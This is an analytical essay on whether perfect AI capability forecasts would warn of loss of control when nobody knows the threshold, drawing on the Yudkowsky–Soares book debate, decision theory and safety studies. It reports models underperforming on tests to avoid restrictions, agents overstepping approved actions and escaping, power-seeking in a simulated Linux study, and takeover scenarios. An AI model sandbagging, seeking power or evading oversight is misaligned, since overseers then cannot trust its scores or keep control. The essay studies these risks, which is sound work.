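# Would perfect AI capability forecasts help if nobody knows where loss of control begins?

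## Predictable progress and the unknown point of danger

Capability forecasting means predicting what an artificial intelligence (AI) model will be able to do before anyone has trained or tested it. A capability is anything a model can do, such as finding a flaw in software or finishing a week of an engineer's work, whether or not it tends to do it. Forecasters can draw on past trends because progress in AI has been fairly regular. When developers train a language model with more computing power and data, its errors fall along a curve that they can estimate from smaller models. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. That length has grown roughly exponentially for several years.

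Some people find this regularity reassuring about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably correct, restrain or shut down AI systems and cannot regain that ability. They reason that if progress comes in small, foreseeable steps, people should see the danger coming. The objection is that foreseeing the next model may help very little if nobody knows which capabilities make loss of control possible.

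Both positions took their current form in the debate over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit long concerned about advanced AI. They argue that an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses people at mental work generally, would kill everyone if any company built it with anything like present methods, partly because humanity gets only one attempt at making such a system safe. Critics disputed the claim that there is only one attempt, and several of them pointed out that AI capabilities have improved smoothly.

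### The case for more than one chance

Clara Collier, editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, counts herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligence, but *More Was Possible* (2025), her review of the book, is hostile. She writes that AI progress has been fast but has also followed "fairly predictable scaling laws". She recalls that Yudkowsky once expected AI to pass almost instantly from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, whereas real systems have spent years in between. If progress is continuous, even if it is also relatively fast, she argues, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal".

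That inference is a large step from the shape of a curve to the number of mistakes humanity can survive. Collier connects the two through a belief she attributes to most people in the field, that future systems will resemble present ones closely enough for work on present ones to be useful preparation. Yudkowsky had told her, in response to an earlier draft, that his arguments do not depend on a sudden leap in capability, but she did not accept this. Later, in a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, she conceded that her formulation had been too extreme. She kept a narrower claim, that the book's scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI of general human ability and the systems before it.

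Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the case at more length in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. He mainly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares treat a matter of degree as binary. He describes capability growth as "continuous (though exponential!)" and sees no evidence of a distinct "before" and "after". Models' skills are also uneven. A model that matches a person's exam score will usually not match that person at other work, so different skills will pass the human level at different times, with no single moment when AI as a whole becomes superhuman. He adds that people who must defend themselves against AI systems will have AI systems of their own.

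Barak favours iterative deployment, which means releasing gradually stronger models and correcting problems as they appear. In the comments under his post, he describes models taking on assignments that last minutes, then days, then months, much as an intern becomes a junior employee and eventually runs a team. In hacking, for example, he expects AI to reach the level of a top human expert, then a top hacking team, then a leading state, with gaps between those points long enough to matter. In his view, a tendency to act covertly would show up along the way in failures of growing size, and if things go badly in the end, humanity will have "had many shots and missed them all".

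*No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 article in the AI newsletter Transformer, contains nearly the same argument about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The argument is that progress has been more incremental than some feared, so researchers can iterate and need not succeed on the first try.

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), Barak nevertheless judges that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. He sees capabilities still growing exponentially, with a possible recent upward bend as AI starts to speed up its own development. When a commenter pressed him on whether AI could ever take over, he answered that once societies rely on AI throughout their infrastructure, all the models suddenly turning malicious at once could do any amount of damage, quite possibly up to extinction. So he grants that AI could become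 capable enough for this to happen, but disagrees about whether people would reach that point without having learned what they needed.

### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky replied in the first comment under Barak's post that his concern is the gap between a world in which "you can observe your failures and learn from them" and one in which "failure kills the observer". A smooth transition between those worlds does not remove the difficulty, because methods developed while failure was survivable still have to work once it is not.

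Another commenter in the same thread quotes the book's definition of the two periods. In the period before, AI is neither powerful enough to kill everyone nor able to resist attempts to change its goals. In the period after, a superintelligence must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. This definition doesn't require a jump in the capability curve, just as water behind a dam can rise steadily and still overflow when it reaches the top. Collier and the book may therefore be partly addressing different questions, since she is looking for a discontinuity in what AI can do, and the book describes a discontinuity in what happens when something goes wrong.

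Yudkowsky and Soares set the argument out most fully in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement. An AI that people can test safely has no realistic way of killing everyone, and if it perceives its position correctly, it sees no such option. An AI on the far side of the gap does see one. They illustrate this with a co-worker called Bob, whom somebody proposes to make dictator of the country. If Bob were first made mock dictator of a town, his good conduct there would be poor evidence of how he would behave with real power, because the neighbours are watching and can still beat him up or deny him the job, whereas a real dictator can order the army to intimidate parliament.

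One way to stage the real situation is to convince a weaker model that it has a weapon and train it not to use it. They object that a model weak enough to fall for a fake weapon is a different system from one that builds a real weapon and understands it in detail. Applying results from the staged case to the real one requires a theory of how AI minds change as they grow more capable, and nobody has been able to test such a theory on a system that could take over. The phrase "first critical try" refers to the first time an AI system could take over if it tried, when nobody could correct a failure afterwards.

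Yudkowsky's May 2026 essay *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* returns to the subject, drawing its main examples from spaceflight and war. NASA launched the Mars Observer probe in September 1992 and lost contact with it 330 days later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. Yudkowsky points out that although the probe travelled to Mars gradually, NASA still had only one try at the mission. The probe's path was also highly predictable. Navigators could compute where it would be on any given day, but those calculations had no bearing on whether vapour was building up in the feed lines.

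He also answers the point that many errors along the way are harmless, arguing that an undertaking can include recoverable mistakes without being recoverable as a whole. For example, he writes that a founder can try many times to design a good athletic shoe but gets only one attempt at the shoe company.

These examples are open to challenge. NASA builds each probe specially for its mission, while AI developers produce long runs of related models. Barak also complains that the book dwells on reactors and spacecraft that failed and passes over the ones that worked. A commenter on his post makes a probably better objection, that conditions before and after the gap differ but "might be similar in the relevant respects", just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky's argument is too abstract to establish that the risk in crossing is high. The gap may also have no sharp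 edge. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success might attempt a takeover anyway if it expected stronger models to replace it, and a failed attempt would be a warning. But all of these replies concern how likely people are to cross the gap safely, and the hopeful side has offered much less on where it lies.

### Why nobody can place the threshold

The loss-of-control threshold is the level of AI capability at which loss of control becomes possible under given conditions in the world. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, another page of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they think nobody can locate such thresholds. They accept for the sake of argument that METR's curve is smooth, but reply that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, and use nuclear fission as the standard example.

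In a chain reaction, neutrons split atoms and release more neutrons. Whether the reaction grows or dies out depends on the multiplication factor, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. Over a thousand generations, a factor of 0.99 shrinks the neutron population to about 1/23,000 of its original size, while a factor of 1.01 multiplies it by about 21,000. Adding a little more uranium moves the factor smoothly from 0.99 to 1.01, and the underlying physics stays the same.

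Reactor engineers know that a reactor becomes critical when its neutron multiplication factor reaches one, and instruments can show them how close it is. There is no such number for intelligence. The nearest thing to a precedent is the difference between humans and chimpanzees. As Yudkowsky and Soares describe it, the two brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra engineering module to explain why they reached the moon and chimpanzees did not. Human brains are wired differently and have a more developed prefrontal cortex, but the largest anatomical difference is that they are three or four times the size. Brains became slightly bigger and better over many generations, yet the gap in what the two species can do is enormous.

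Nobody knows which change was responsible. It may have been communication, or a grasp of abstract concepts that made communication useful. It may have been a combination of abilities that was of little use until each one was good enough, or something researchers are not considering. If biologists knew, developers might know what to look for in a model. Instead, Yudkowsky and Soares write, people are "flying blind", and nobody can look at a current model and tell how far it is from a similar change. Making models three or four times larger might be enough, or the field might need a new architecture and a decade of research. Models can grow that much quickly. GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is about 1.8 trillion.

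Human evolution provides only one example of such a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it may have no counterpart in AI, since language models had some knowledge of language and science from the start. More importantly for this question, the change in early humans was in what they could do, while the loss-of-control threshold also depends on the world around the AI, including how well people can defend themselves. The comparison is decent evidence that gradual growth can lead to a drastic change and that experts can fail to identify the cause even in hindsight, but it is weak evidence about where, or how abruptly, AI would reach a similar point.

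The authors say their case for disaster does not rest on threshold effects or on a fast takeoff (a rapid climb from below human ability to far above it). It requires only that AI keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until it surpasses people. Even perfectly steady progress of this kind would cross the loss-of-control threshold.

### The ladder in the dark

Transformer's *Book Review* reproduces a passage from near the end of the book in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below it, going from 10 billion dollars to 50 billion, 250 billion and then 1.25 trillion. If anyone reaches the top rung, the ladder explodes and kills everyone, and "nobody knows where the ladder ends".

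Each rung pays five times as much as the one before, so the next payment is always more than four times the sum of all the payments so far, and the temptation to keep climbing grows with height. A company that stops leaves the next payment to a rival and is no safer, because the explosion also kills the people who stayed below. Yudkowsky and Soares write that nobody can be sure the next rung is the fatal one, rather than one that makes the first company to reach it rich and famous, and that if the climbers cannot stop while that doubt remains, "we predictably die". In April 2026, Yudkowsky called in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* for a law that halts the growth of general AI capabilities at a conservative line, because people do not know "how much further we can dance across this minefield".

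Barak thinks the ladder is a poor analogy for AI development so far, because every rung before the last brings only money, whereas he expects accidents of increasing severity on the way up. The analogy is also harsher than the definition of the threshold, since the top rung makes death certain while a model above the threshold makes loss of control possible. But it captures the dispute very well in one respect, because it separates two things a climber in the dark doesn't know, what the next rung is like and where the ladder ends. The predictability that Collier and Barak point to concerns the next rung.

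Suppose the hopeful side gets all the predictability it could want. Progress never jumps, and before every training run the developer receives a complete and correct forecast of what the new model will be able to do, how reliably and at what cost. Neither Collier nor Barak claims that forecasts are anywhere near this good, but assuming they are lets us examine the value of prediction without settling how smooth progress will be. Would a developer who had such a forecast, but did not know where loss of control begins, have any better idea whether to build the next model?

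## The argument that a forecast alone gives no warning

The sceptical answer is no, and it takes only four lines to state. T stands for the loss-of-control threshold.

1. A warning has to tell models that are safe to build from models that are dangerous.
2. A capability forecast gives the level that the next model will reach.
3. It does not give T, the level at which danger begins, and nobody knows T from any other source.
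4. So a capability forecast is not a warning.

Line 2 holds by assumption, because the forecast is complete and correct. Line 3 is a claim about what people currently know, so it needs evidence. In line 1, "tell" can mean tell for certain or tell better than chance, and the argument depends on which meaning is used.

### How well does anyone know T?

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), is the broadest survey of expert knowledge on this question. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. The report lists thresholds among the gaps in the evidence on loss of control. According to the report, it is difficult to assess the point at which a model would be likely enough to undermine control to justify compulsory precautions.

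Experts roughly agree that to escape human control, a model would have to hide what it was doing from its overseers, plan and act on its own in complicated surroundings, and resist attempts to regain control. They do not agree on which combination of these abilities would be enough, or at what level. Bengio and colleagues add that even if everyone agreed on thresholds, people would have trouble telling when a model had crossed one, because capabilities may interact in ways that nobody understands well. If there were separate danger levels for hacking and long-term planning, and a perfect forecast put the next model slightly below both, nobody could rule out that the two skills together were already enough.

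Their threshold differs a little from T because where to make precautions compulsory depends partly on how much risk a society will accept. But T is probably no easier to find, since it shifts with the conditions in which people use a model. A model that can open accounts with cloud computing providers has chances to copy itself that an equally clever customer service chatbot lacks.

One response is to pick something measurable and declare it the limit. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including some who favoured such red lines, cautioned that the more exactly one defines a threshold, for instance as a score on a particular test, the less well it matches the danger it was meant to mark. They were discussing runaway AI research, but the same problem applies to loss of control, where *The Loss of Control Playbook*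 (2025) also expects the critical level of each capability to be hard to forecast.

Still, people know something about T. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) repeated that judgement in August, while noting growing evidence of each of the relevant abilities. It relied on the earlier assessment, so it adds little independent support. If the judgement was right, T was above the level of the models of that time, which gives a lower bound on T but leaves its location very uncertain. Line 3 is therefore true in the sense that people have only a spread of guesses about T. Decision theory can answer whether a forecast would help someone in that position.

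### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is how much better someone expects to do by learning something before deciding than by deciding without it. The engineer Ronald Howard named the idea in 1966. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) uses his definition in a model of groups that face a threshold of unknown height. The value is the average payoff from learning the answer and then picking the best act for it, minus the payoff from the best single act chosen without knowing the answer. If the same act is best whatever the answer, the difference is zero.

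In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value in this sense. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof, which is short. For each possible result k of an experiment and each available act j, let g(k, j) be the probability of k multiplied by the payoff to expect from j when k turns up. Someone who decides at once must use one act for all the results, so she adds up g over the results and then takes the act with the best total. Someone who looks first takes the best act for each result and then adds. The second procedure never gives less:

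$$\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$$

The two sides are equal only when one act is at least as good as every other, whatever the result. Before Good, Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of the argument in an unpublished note in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) draws attention to another that Hosiasson published in 1931.

The theorem implies that a free and correct forecast of AI capabilities cannot leave a sensible developer worse off on average. It also implies that even a perfectly accurate forecast has no value to her if she would do the same thing after every forecast she might receive.

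### A ten-level example

Suppose T is equally likely to be any of the levels 1 to 10 above today's best model. The next model is equally likely to be one or four levels above today's best, and we lose control if it reaches T. Building it brings a benefit B = 1, losing control causes harm L, and pausing has value 0.

The hazard of a step is the probability that it crosses the threshold, T, given that no earlier step did. A one-level step crosses only if T is at level 1, so its hazard is 10 per cent. A four-level step crosses if T is anywhere from level 1 to level 4, so its hazard is 40 per cent. For a developer who does not know which step is coming, the hazard is the average of the two, 25 per cent.

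If L is 100, building without any information yields 1 − 25 = −24 on average, so the developer pauses and gets 0. With a perfect forecast, she still pauses and gets 0, because building yields 1 − 10 = −9 if the forecast shows a one-level step and 1 − 40 = −39 if it shows a four-level step.

If she instead knows T but has no forecast, she builds only when T is at level 5 or above, where both possible steps are safe. That happens in six cases out of ten and she collects 1 each time, so she expects 0.6. She doesn't build at level 1, because both steps would cross T, or at levels 2, 3 and 4, because the larger step would cross it and an even chance of losing 100 is far too much to risk. If she has the forecast as well, she can also build when T is at level 2, 3 or 4 and the step is the small one. That happens 15 per cent of the time and raises her expected payoff to 0.75.

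The same calculation with L = 4 comes out differently.

| What the developer knows | Expected payoff, L = 100 | Expected payoff, L = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the next step nor T | 0 | 0 |
| The next step (a perfect forecast) | 0 | 0.3 |
| T | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.75 |

With L = 4, building without a forecast has an expected payoff of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as pausing. A forecast of a one-level step raises the expected payoff from building to 0.6, and a forecast of a four-level step lowers it to −0.6. The developer therefore builds after the first forecast and pauses after the second. Since the two forecasts are equally likely, her expected payoff is 0.3, even though she knows no more about T than she did when L was 100. In Good's terms, the small step contributes 0.3 to the expected payoff from building and the large step contributes −0.3. Without a forecast she has to make one choice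 for both steps, so the two contributions cancel if she builds. A forecast lets her choose separately for each step, so she keeps the 0.3.

The two kinds of knowledge also combine differently in the two cases. When the loss is 100, the forecast is worth nothing alone and 0.15 to someone who knows T, so knowing T makes it more valuable. When the loss is 4, it is worth 0.3 alone and only 0.15 to someone who knows T, because each piece of information partly replaces the other. Economists call the first pattern complements and the second substitutes, but *When are signals complements or substitutes?* (Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer, 2013) reserves those words for pairs of signals that behave the same way in every decision problem, so a capability forecast and the location of T are neither. People who disagree about whether forecasts are useful without a known threshold may simply be assuming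 different losses.

### When the forecast changes the decision

Building yields 1 minus the hazard times L, so the developer should build whenever the hazard is smaller than B/L. She should therefore take the one-level step if L is below 10 and the four-level step if L is below 2.5. A forecast alone changes her decision only when L is between 2.5 and 10. Below that range she builds whatever the forecast, and above it she pauses. The forecast's value rises from zero at L = 2.5 to a peak of 0.3 at L = 4, then falls back to zero at L = 10. Knowing T, by contrast, is worth the same 0.6 to her whether L is 10 or 10 million.

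Weather forecasters have long known about this kind of band. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* considers people who can pay C to avoid losing L in bad weather. They should protect themselves when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. Richardson calculated what five-day rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts were worth to different users in the winter of 2001–02. Users whose C/L was about 0.3 got up to 40 per cent of the benefit that perfect forecasts would have brought them. Users above 0.6 or below 0.2 got nothing from the same forecasts. People whose potential loss is very large compared with the cost of protection protect themselves every day, so they have no use for a forecast that is sometimes wrong.

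A developer who pauses gives up B, so B takes the place of C. Richardson treats a forecast as an alarm and shows that it is worth most to users whose C/L equals the average frequency of the event. Here that frequency is 25 per cent, which gives L = 4, the peak already found. By his formula, the largest share of the perfect-information benefit that an alarm can provide is its hit rate minus its false alarm rate. If a forecast of a four-level step counts as the alarm, it sounds before 80 per cent of the crossings and 40 per cent of the safe steps, so the largest share is 40 per cent. This matches the table, since 0.3 is 40 per cent of 0.75.

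So a forecast of capability can be a warning even though nobody has located T, because bigger steps are more likely to cross a threshold that could be anywhere. It is a rather poor warning, with many false alarms and some missed crossings, but people keep smoke detectors despite their false alarms. The absolute form of the argument is false. If line 1 requires a warning to be certain, hardly anything counts as a warning, and if it requires only that a warning be better than chance, line 4 does not follow.

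If a developer has only a spread of guesses about T, the objection still holds when the loss is very large, but not when it is moderate. At L = 100 she is already pausing, so another warning would not change her decision. A reassuring forecast would change it only by bringing the hazard below 1 per cent, and the most reassuring forecast she can get leaves it at 10 per cent. The people who press the objection hardest believe that the loss is everyone's life, which is far above the range where a forecast matters.

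### Changing the assumptions

The example makes the forecast look more useful by fixing the benefit, so that a small step brings in as much as a large one and is clearly worth taking. Suppose instead that each level of capability is worth 1. A step of s levels then has an expected value of s minus s/10 times L, or s(1 − L/10), and whether that is positive depends only on L. The developer builds every time if L is under 10 and pauses every time if it is over 10, so the forecast never changes the decision and is worthless however large L is. Real benefits are unlikely to be exactly proportional, since a model slightly better than its rivals may win most of the customers. But a forecast alone is useful only when the danger of some steps is out of proportion to their benefit, and it is far from obvious that AI development offers many such steps.

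The example can also understate the forecast's value because it assumes that people lose control of every model that reaches T. Bengio and colleagues name two conditions besides capability: the model must tend to use its abilities harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. If a model above T had only a one in twenty chance of taking control, the expected loss would fall from 100 to 5, and the forecast would be useful again. But when the loss is a million times the benefit, the forecast makes a difference only if that chance is between 2.5 and 10 in a million. Few people who worry about loss of control would put it that low.

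Pausing also has drawbacks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and research on safety. It separates the danger of moving to a stronger model from the danger of operating existing ones. A pause avoids only the first danger. It also deprives customers of services and may let a competitor catch up, which on the estimate the paper uses would take about a year if the leader stopped completely. In the example, suppose a pause causes a loss of K instead of nothing. The band in which the forecast matters then moves up to between 2.5(1 + K) and 10(1 + K). For it to reach L = 100, the loss from pausing would have to be at least nine times the value of the next model.

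Competition can produce a very similar result. If there is a 95 per cent chance that a rival would build the same model anyway, one company's pause prevents only 5 per cent of the expected loss, so the company again counts a loss of 100 as 5. It would then build when it foresaw a small step and hold back when it foresaw a large one, which looks like responsible use of a forecast. But for everyone else the loss is still 100 and neither step is worth the risk, so a forecast can be valuable to each company without helping the public.

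If several developers tried to stop together, knowing T would probably help them more than knowing each other's next steps. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews laboratory games in which players pay into a common fund to avoid crossing a line beyond which they all lose. Groups coordinate well when they know where the line is, but coordination collapses when its position is uncertain, though players still cooperate more than they do with no line at all. Fernández Domingos and colleagues let simulated players pay to learn the threshold, and found that groups succeeded more often when the information was cheap and less often when it was expensive. When buyers shared what they had learned with their group, cooperation took hold at lower levels of risk. These games involve small sums or simulated points, so they are weak evidence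 about AI companies. Still, the players lacked knowledge of where the line was, which a capability forecast would not provide.

The example also assumes that everyone has the same guesses about T. Suppose an optimist thinks T is equally likely to be anywhere from level 1 to level 100. For her the hazard is 1 per cent for a small step and 4 per cent for a large one, and a forecast changes her decision when L is between 25 and 100. At L = 50 she would build after a forecast of a small step and pause after a forecast of a large one, while a colleague who spreads his guesses over ten levels would pause in both cases. They can both reason correctly from the same perfect forecast and still disagree about whether it helped. This may be part of the disagreement between Collier and Barak and Yudkowsky. People who think the threshold is probably far away have more use for forecasts when the stakes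 are high, and a better forecast would not settle the disagreement, because it is about T.

Developers also take many steps. Four one-level steps carry the same total hazard as a single four-level step, 40 per cent, if nobody does anything useful in between. Each safe step rules out some positions for T and so changes the hazard of the next, but that alone does not lower the total. Gradual progress helps to the extent that people use the intervals to learn something, strengthen their defences or stop.

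Putting capability on one scale is the crudest assumption of all. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) also make it in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, where they rank all dangers in a single order of severity and ask how soon testers would notice that a model had passed a given point. They take that point as an input, so their model does not address the problem of finding it. With many abilities in play, T is a boundary rather than a single point, and a large step may run parallel to it without bringing a model any closer to it. "Four levels up" is then too little information to give a hazard. A detailed forecast might do better than the example suggests if people knew which abilities mattered, but it might do worse if the dangerous combination was one that nobody had thought to look at.

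Good's theorem also assumes, as Skyrms makes explicit, that the decision-maker is sure she will draw the right conclusion from what she learns and then choose the best act. Not every developer meets this condition. A developer who builds every model out of habit, even though L is 100, has an expected payoff of −24. If a forecast of a large step frightens her into pausing, but she still builds after a forecast of a small one, her expected payoff rises to −4.5, though always pausing would be better still. A forecast that would be worthless to a careful developer can therefore prevent a lot of harm when the developer takes too many risks.

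### Time to prepare

So far the developer has had two options, to build or to pause, but people usually want forecasts so that they can prepare. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls reliable prediction an important goal because it would let developers act before a risk materialises. Tests on a finished AI system come later than a forecast would. In the model by Bova and colleagues, the chance that testers have detected a crossing is zero when it happens and rises only as capability moves further past the threshold.

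Testing can itself be dangerous. Good also assumes that the experiment leaves the world as it was. Skyrms illustrates this assumption with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. Unlike making a forecast beforehand, building a model to find out whether it lies above T violates this assumption.

Some preparations don't depend on knowing T, the capability level at which loss of control begins. If a forecast shows that next year's model will find flaws in common software, companies can start repairing the software now. Preparing for loss of control itself is harder to schedule. Bengio and colleagues write that it could require substantial advance work, and that the timing of the risk is unusually unclear. The online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies compares exponential progress to bacteria that double every hour, which take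 a day or two to become visible and then cover the dish within hours. A biologist who knows the doubling time can calculate when the dish will be full, and begin work well before then, only if she also knows the size of the dish. Similarly, a forecaster who knows how many months remain until each level of capability needs to know T to tell a developer by which level a year-long safety project has to be finished.

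A forecast may regain its value even at L = 100 if the developer prepares for every step as if it might cross the threshold. Suppose preparation reduces the payoff by 0.5, half the benefit of the model, and removes 98 per cent of the risk. The average payoff from building is then 0.3 when the step is one level and −0.3 when it is four levels, or 0 without a forecast. A forecast lets the developer build only when the step is one level, which raises the average payoff to 0.15. But the preparation has to be extremely good. If it reduces the payoff by the same amount but leaves more than 5 per cent of the original risk, the developer pauses whatever the forecast, so the forecast is worthless again.

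Gan reaches a similar demand by a different argument. In his scenario, based on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the final model's hazard would be about 57 times the permitted monthly ceiling, so safety research would have to remove about 98 per cent of it. With every chip devoted to safety, this would take at least 17 months if the research is as productive as he assumes, and longer if it is less productive. He argues that extra time has value only if research uses it to increase protection, and nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

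## What a perfect forecast would have to contain

The best reply to the sceptic is that a perfect forecast would cover everything the next model will be able to do, including whether it could take control away from people. A developer should not build the model if the forecast includes that capability, and can go ahead if it doesn't. She doesn't need to know T, because the forecast already shows which side of T the model is on. On this view, the ten-level example was unfair to forecasters because its forecast left out the one capability the developer cared about.

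Whether a perfect forecast would help depends on what it predicts. A score forecast predicts the next model's result on every test anyone has defined. A behaviour forecast predicts what the model would do in any situation someone describes. An outcome forecast predicts what would happen in the world if the developer released the model. People could reasonably call any of these perfect if it was never wrong, but only the outcome forecast settles whether the model can take control.

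### Every score

Suppose a developer correctly predicts that her next model will find 83 per cent of the flaws planted in a hacking test, finish 71 per cent of a set of month-long projects and complete 9 of the 12 steps in an exercise on copying itself to a new server. Even with perfect predictions of the scores, she would still have to work out what the model could do outside the tests.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such results carry over to real deployment. It reviewed 19 studies of properties that could contribute to loss of control, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI making working copies of itself). Three raters independently judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and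 whether its result would hold in real deployment. No study earned the top rating for holding in deployment, and the two studies of autonomous replication had conflicting results. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the review is poor evidence about what AI can do now, but running the same tests on a stronger model would not make the tests more realistic.

Uuk and colleagues add that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous properties both realistically and responsibly. For example, letting a model try to take over the world would show whether it can. If that counts as a defined test, a score forecast contains the threshold, but only because it has become a forecast of outcomes.

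Scores can also understate what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models did worse than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. A perfect forecast of scores would predict these lowered scores.

Many safety scores have another weakness, which is that they measure a model and its surroundings together. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, separates the two. An agent, meaning an AI system that acts through tools over many steps, makes repeated attempts at a task. Let *a* be the probability that an attempt goes beyond what the agent's operators approved, and *b* the probability that the environment lets such an attempt take effect. The probability of an escape on that attempt is

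$$e = a \times b$$

One agent might overstep on half of its attempts in a test environment that blocks 98 per cent of those oversteps, while another oversteps on 1 per cent of its attempts in an environment that blocks none. Both would score 1 per cent for unblocked oversteps. If their operators moved them to an open network and they behaved as before, the first would escape fifty times as often as the second. Bouke cautions that their behaviour would probably change too, because what an agent attempts depends partly on what its environment offers.

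Bouke also reviewed 102 agent-safety evaluations published between January 2025 and September 2026, and none reported everything needed to estimate the full process. In 20 of 22 incidents from the same period, the environment had let an unapproved action take effect. That share is probably inflated, since people are more likely to report such incidents. A developer could know every one of these evaluation scores in advance and be just as uncertain about T as before, so the sceptical argument holds against a forecast of scores.

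### Every action

A behaviour forecast would be far more powerful. Given a full description of a situation, including every instruction, tool and earlier message, it would predict the model's next action. This would remove one of the main worries of Yudkowsky and Soares, who doubt that good conduct in an AI that cannot take over is evidence about an AI that can. A developer could describe a situation that offers a real chance of taking over and see what the model would do, without creating the situation. If the model declined every such chance, a large part of the alignment problem would be gone, and she could worry much less about where T was.

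But she would have to know which situations to describe. Say the forecast shows that the model would try to disable its overseers' monitoring software. To learn what it would do next, she has to describe what happened after the attempt, such as whether the security team noticed, another company's AI blocked it, or somebody cut the power. The forecast doesn't contain that information. Similarly, a complete record of how one chess player answers every position can't give the result of a game without the opponent's moves.

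Whether a model could take control depends on both the model and the world around it, including people, their defences and every other AI system. The threshold for loss of control therefore differs from one world to another. A perfect forecast of the model's behaviour would fully describe the model but not the world around it.

Collier made this point in her comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*. "Taking over the world is a two-place function", she wrote, so it makes no sense to name an IQ at which a system could do it. She expects AIs to exceed human experts across a large range of ability without being able to take over alone, and she thinks what happens in that range depends a lot on how people respond. For example, biologists she had spoken to were very sceptical that an AI could carry out the bioengineering in takeover stories without many rounds of slow experiments. She was arguing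 against Yudkowsky and Soares, but her point also weakens the comfort she took from predictable scaling laws, because those laws describe only the model.

A perfect forecast of an AI system's capabilities would not by itself show whether the system could take control, because the word "can" covers different kinds of ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Success at multiplying two numbers depends on little besides the system, but success at taking control also depends on the people trying to keep it. Similarly, a complete list of a sprinter's abilities would include her time over 100 metres but not whether she will win the next Olympic final, which also depends on the other runners.

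Yudkowsky and Soares answer this reasonably well by arguing that the opponent stops mattering when the gap in ability is wide enough. Anyone can predict that a grandmaster will beat a beginner without knowing the beginner's moves. The rebuttal to Collier similarly argues that a sufficiently advanced misaligned AI would, almost by definition, escape any controls people are likely to have. That is probably right about an AI far enough above us. But if models improve gradually, loss of control would first become possible while success still depends on the state of the world. So the sceptical argument partly holds against a forecast of behaviour. Such a forecast might show that a model would never try to take over, but if the model would try, its developer would still need to know about the world to tell whether it could succeed.

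### Every consequence

An outcome forecast supplies information about both the model and the world, so the sceptical argument fails against it. In the ten-level example, the next step stays below T three times in four. A developer with an outcome forecast would build in exactly those cases and collect 1 each time, so her expected payoff would be 0.75 whether L was 4 or 4 million. She could do no better if she knew both the step and T.

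Nobody offers such a forecast. Scaling laws and trends in task length are forecasts about models, and however accurate they become, they do not cover what people and other AIs will do. An outcome forecast would also have to account for how people react to it. If it predicted disaster, people might strengthen their defences and prevent the disaster, so the forecaster would need to predict the outcome of each possible response.

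*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats capability forecasting as only part of assessing the risk of losing control. It notes that researchers observe the relevant abilities with a particular model, task, environment, budget and scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in repeated steps). To predict consequences, a forecaster would have to know what those conditions will be outside the laboratory.

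A model's **propensity** is what it tends to do. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated Linux computer and looked for power-seeking, such as a model giving itself full administrator rights when asked only to create a read-only account. Across 2,800 tasks, some of which included a threat to terminate the model if it failed too many tests, the corrected rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. The method detected power-seeking every time the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, so the low rates are probably not just due to missed cases. The result is mildly reassuring, but a computer with a list of chores gives a model little power to gain.

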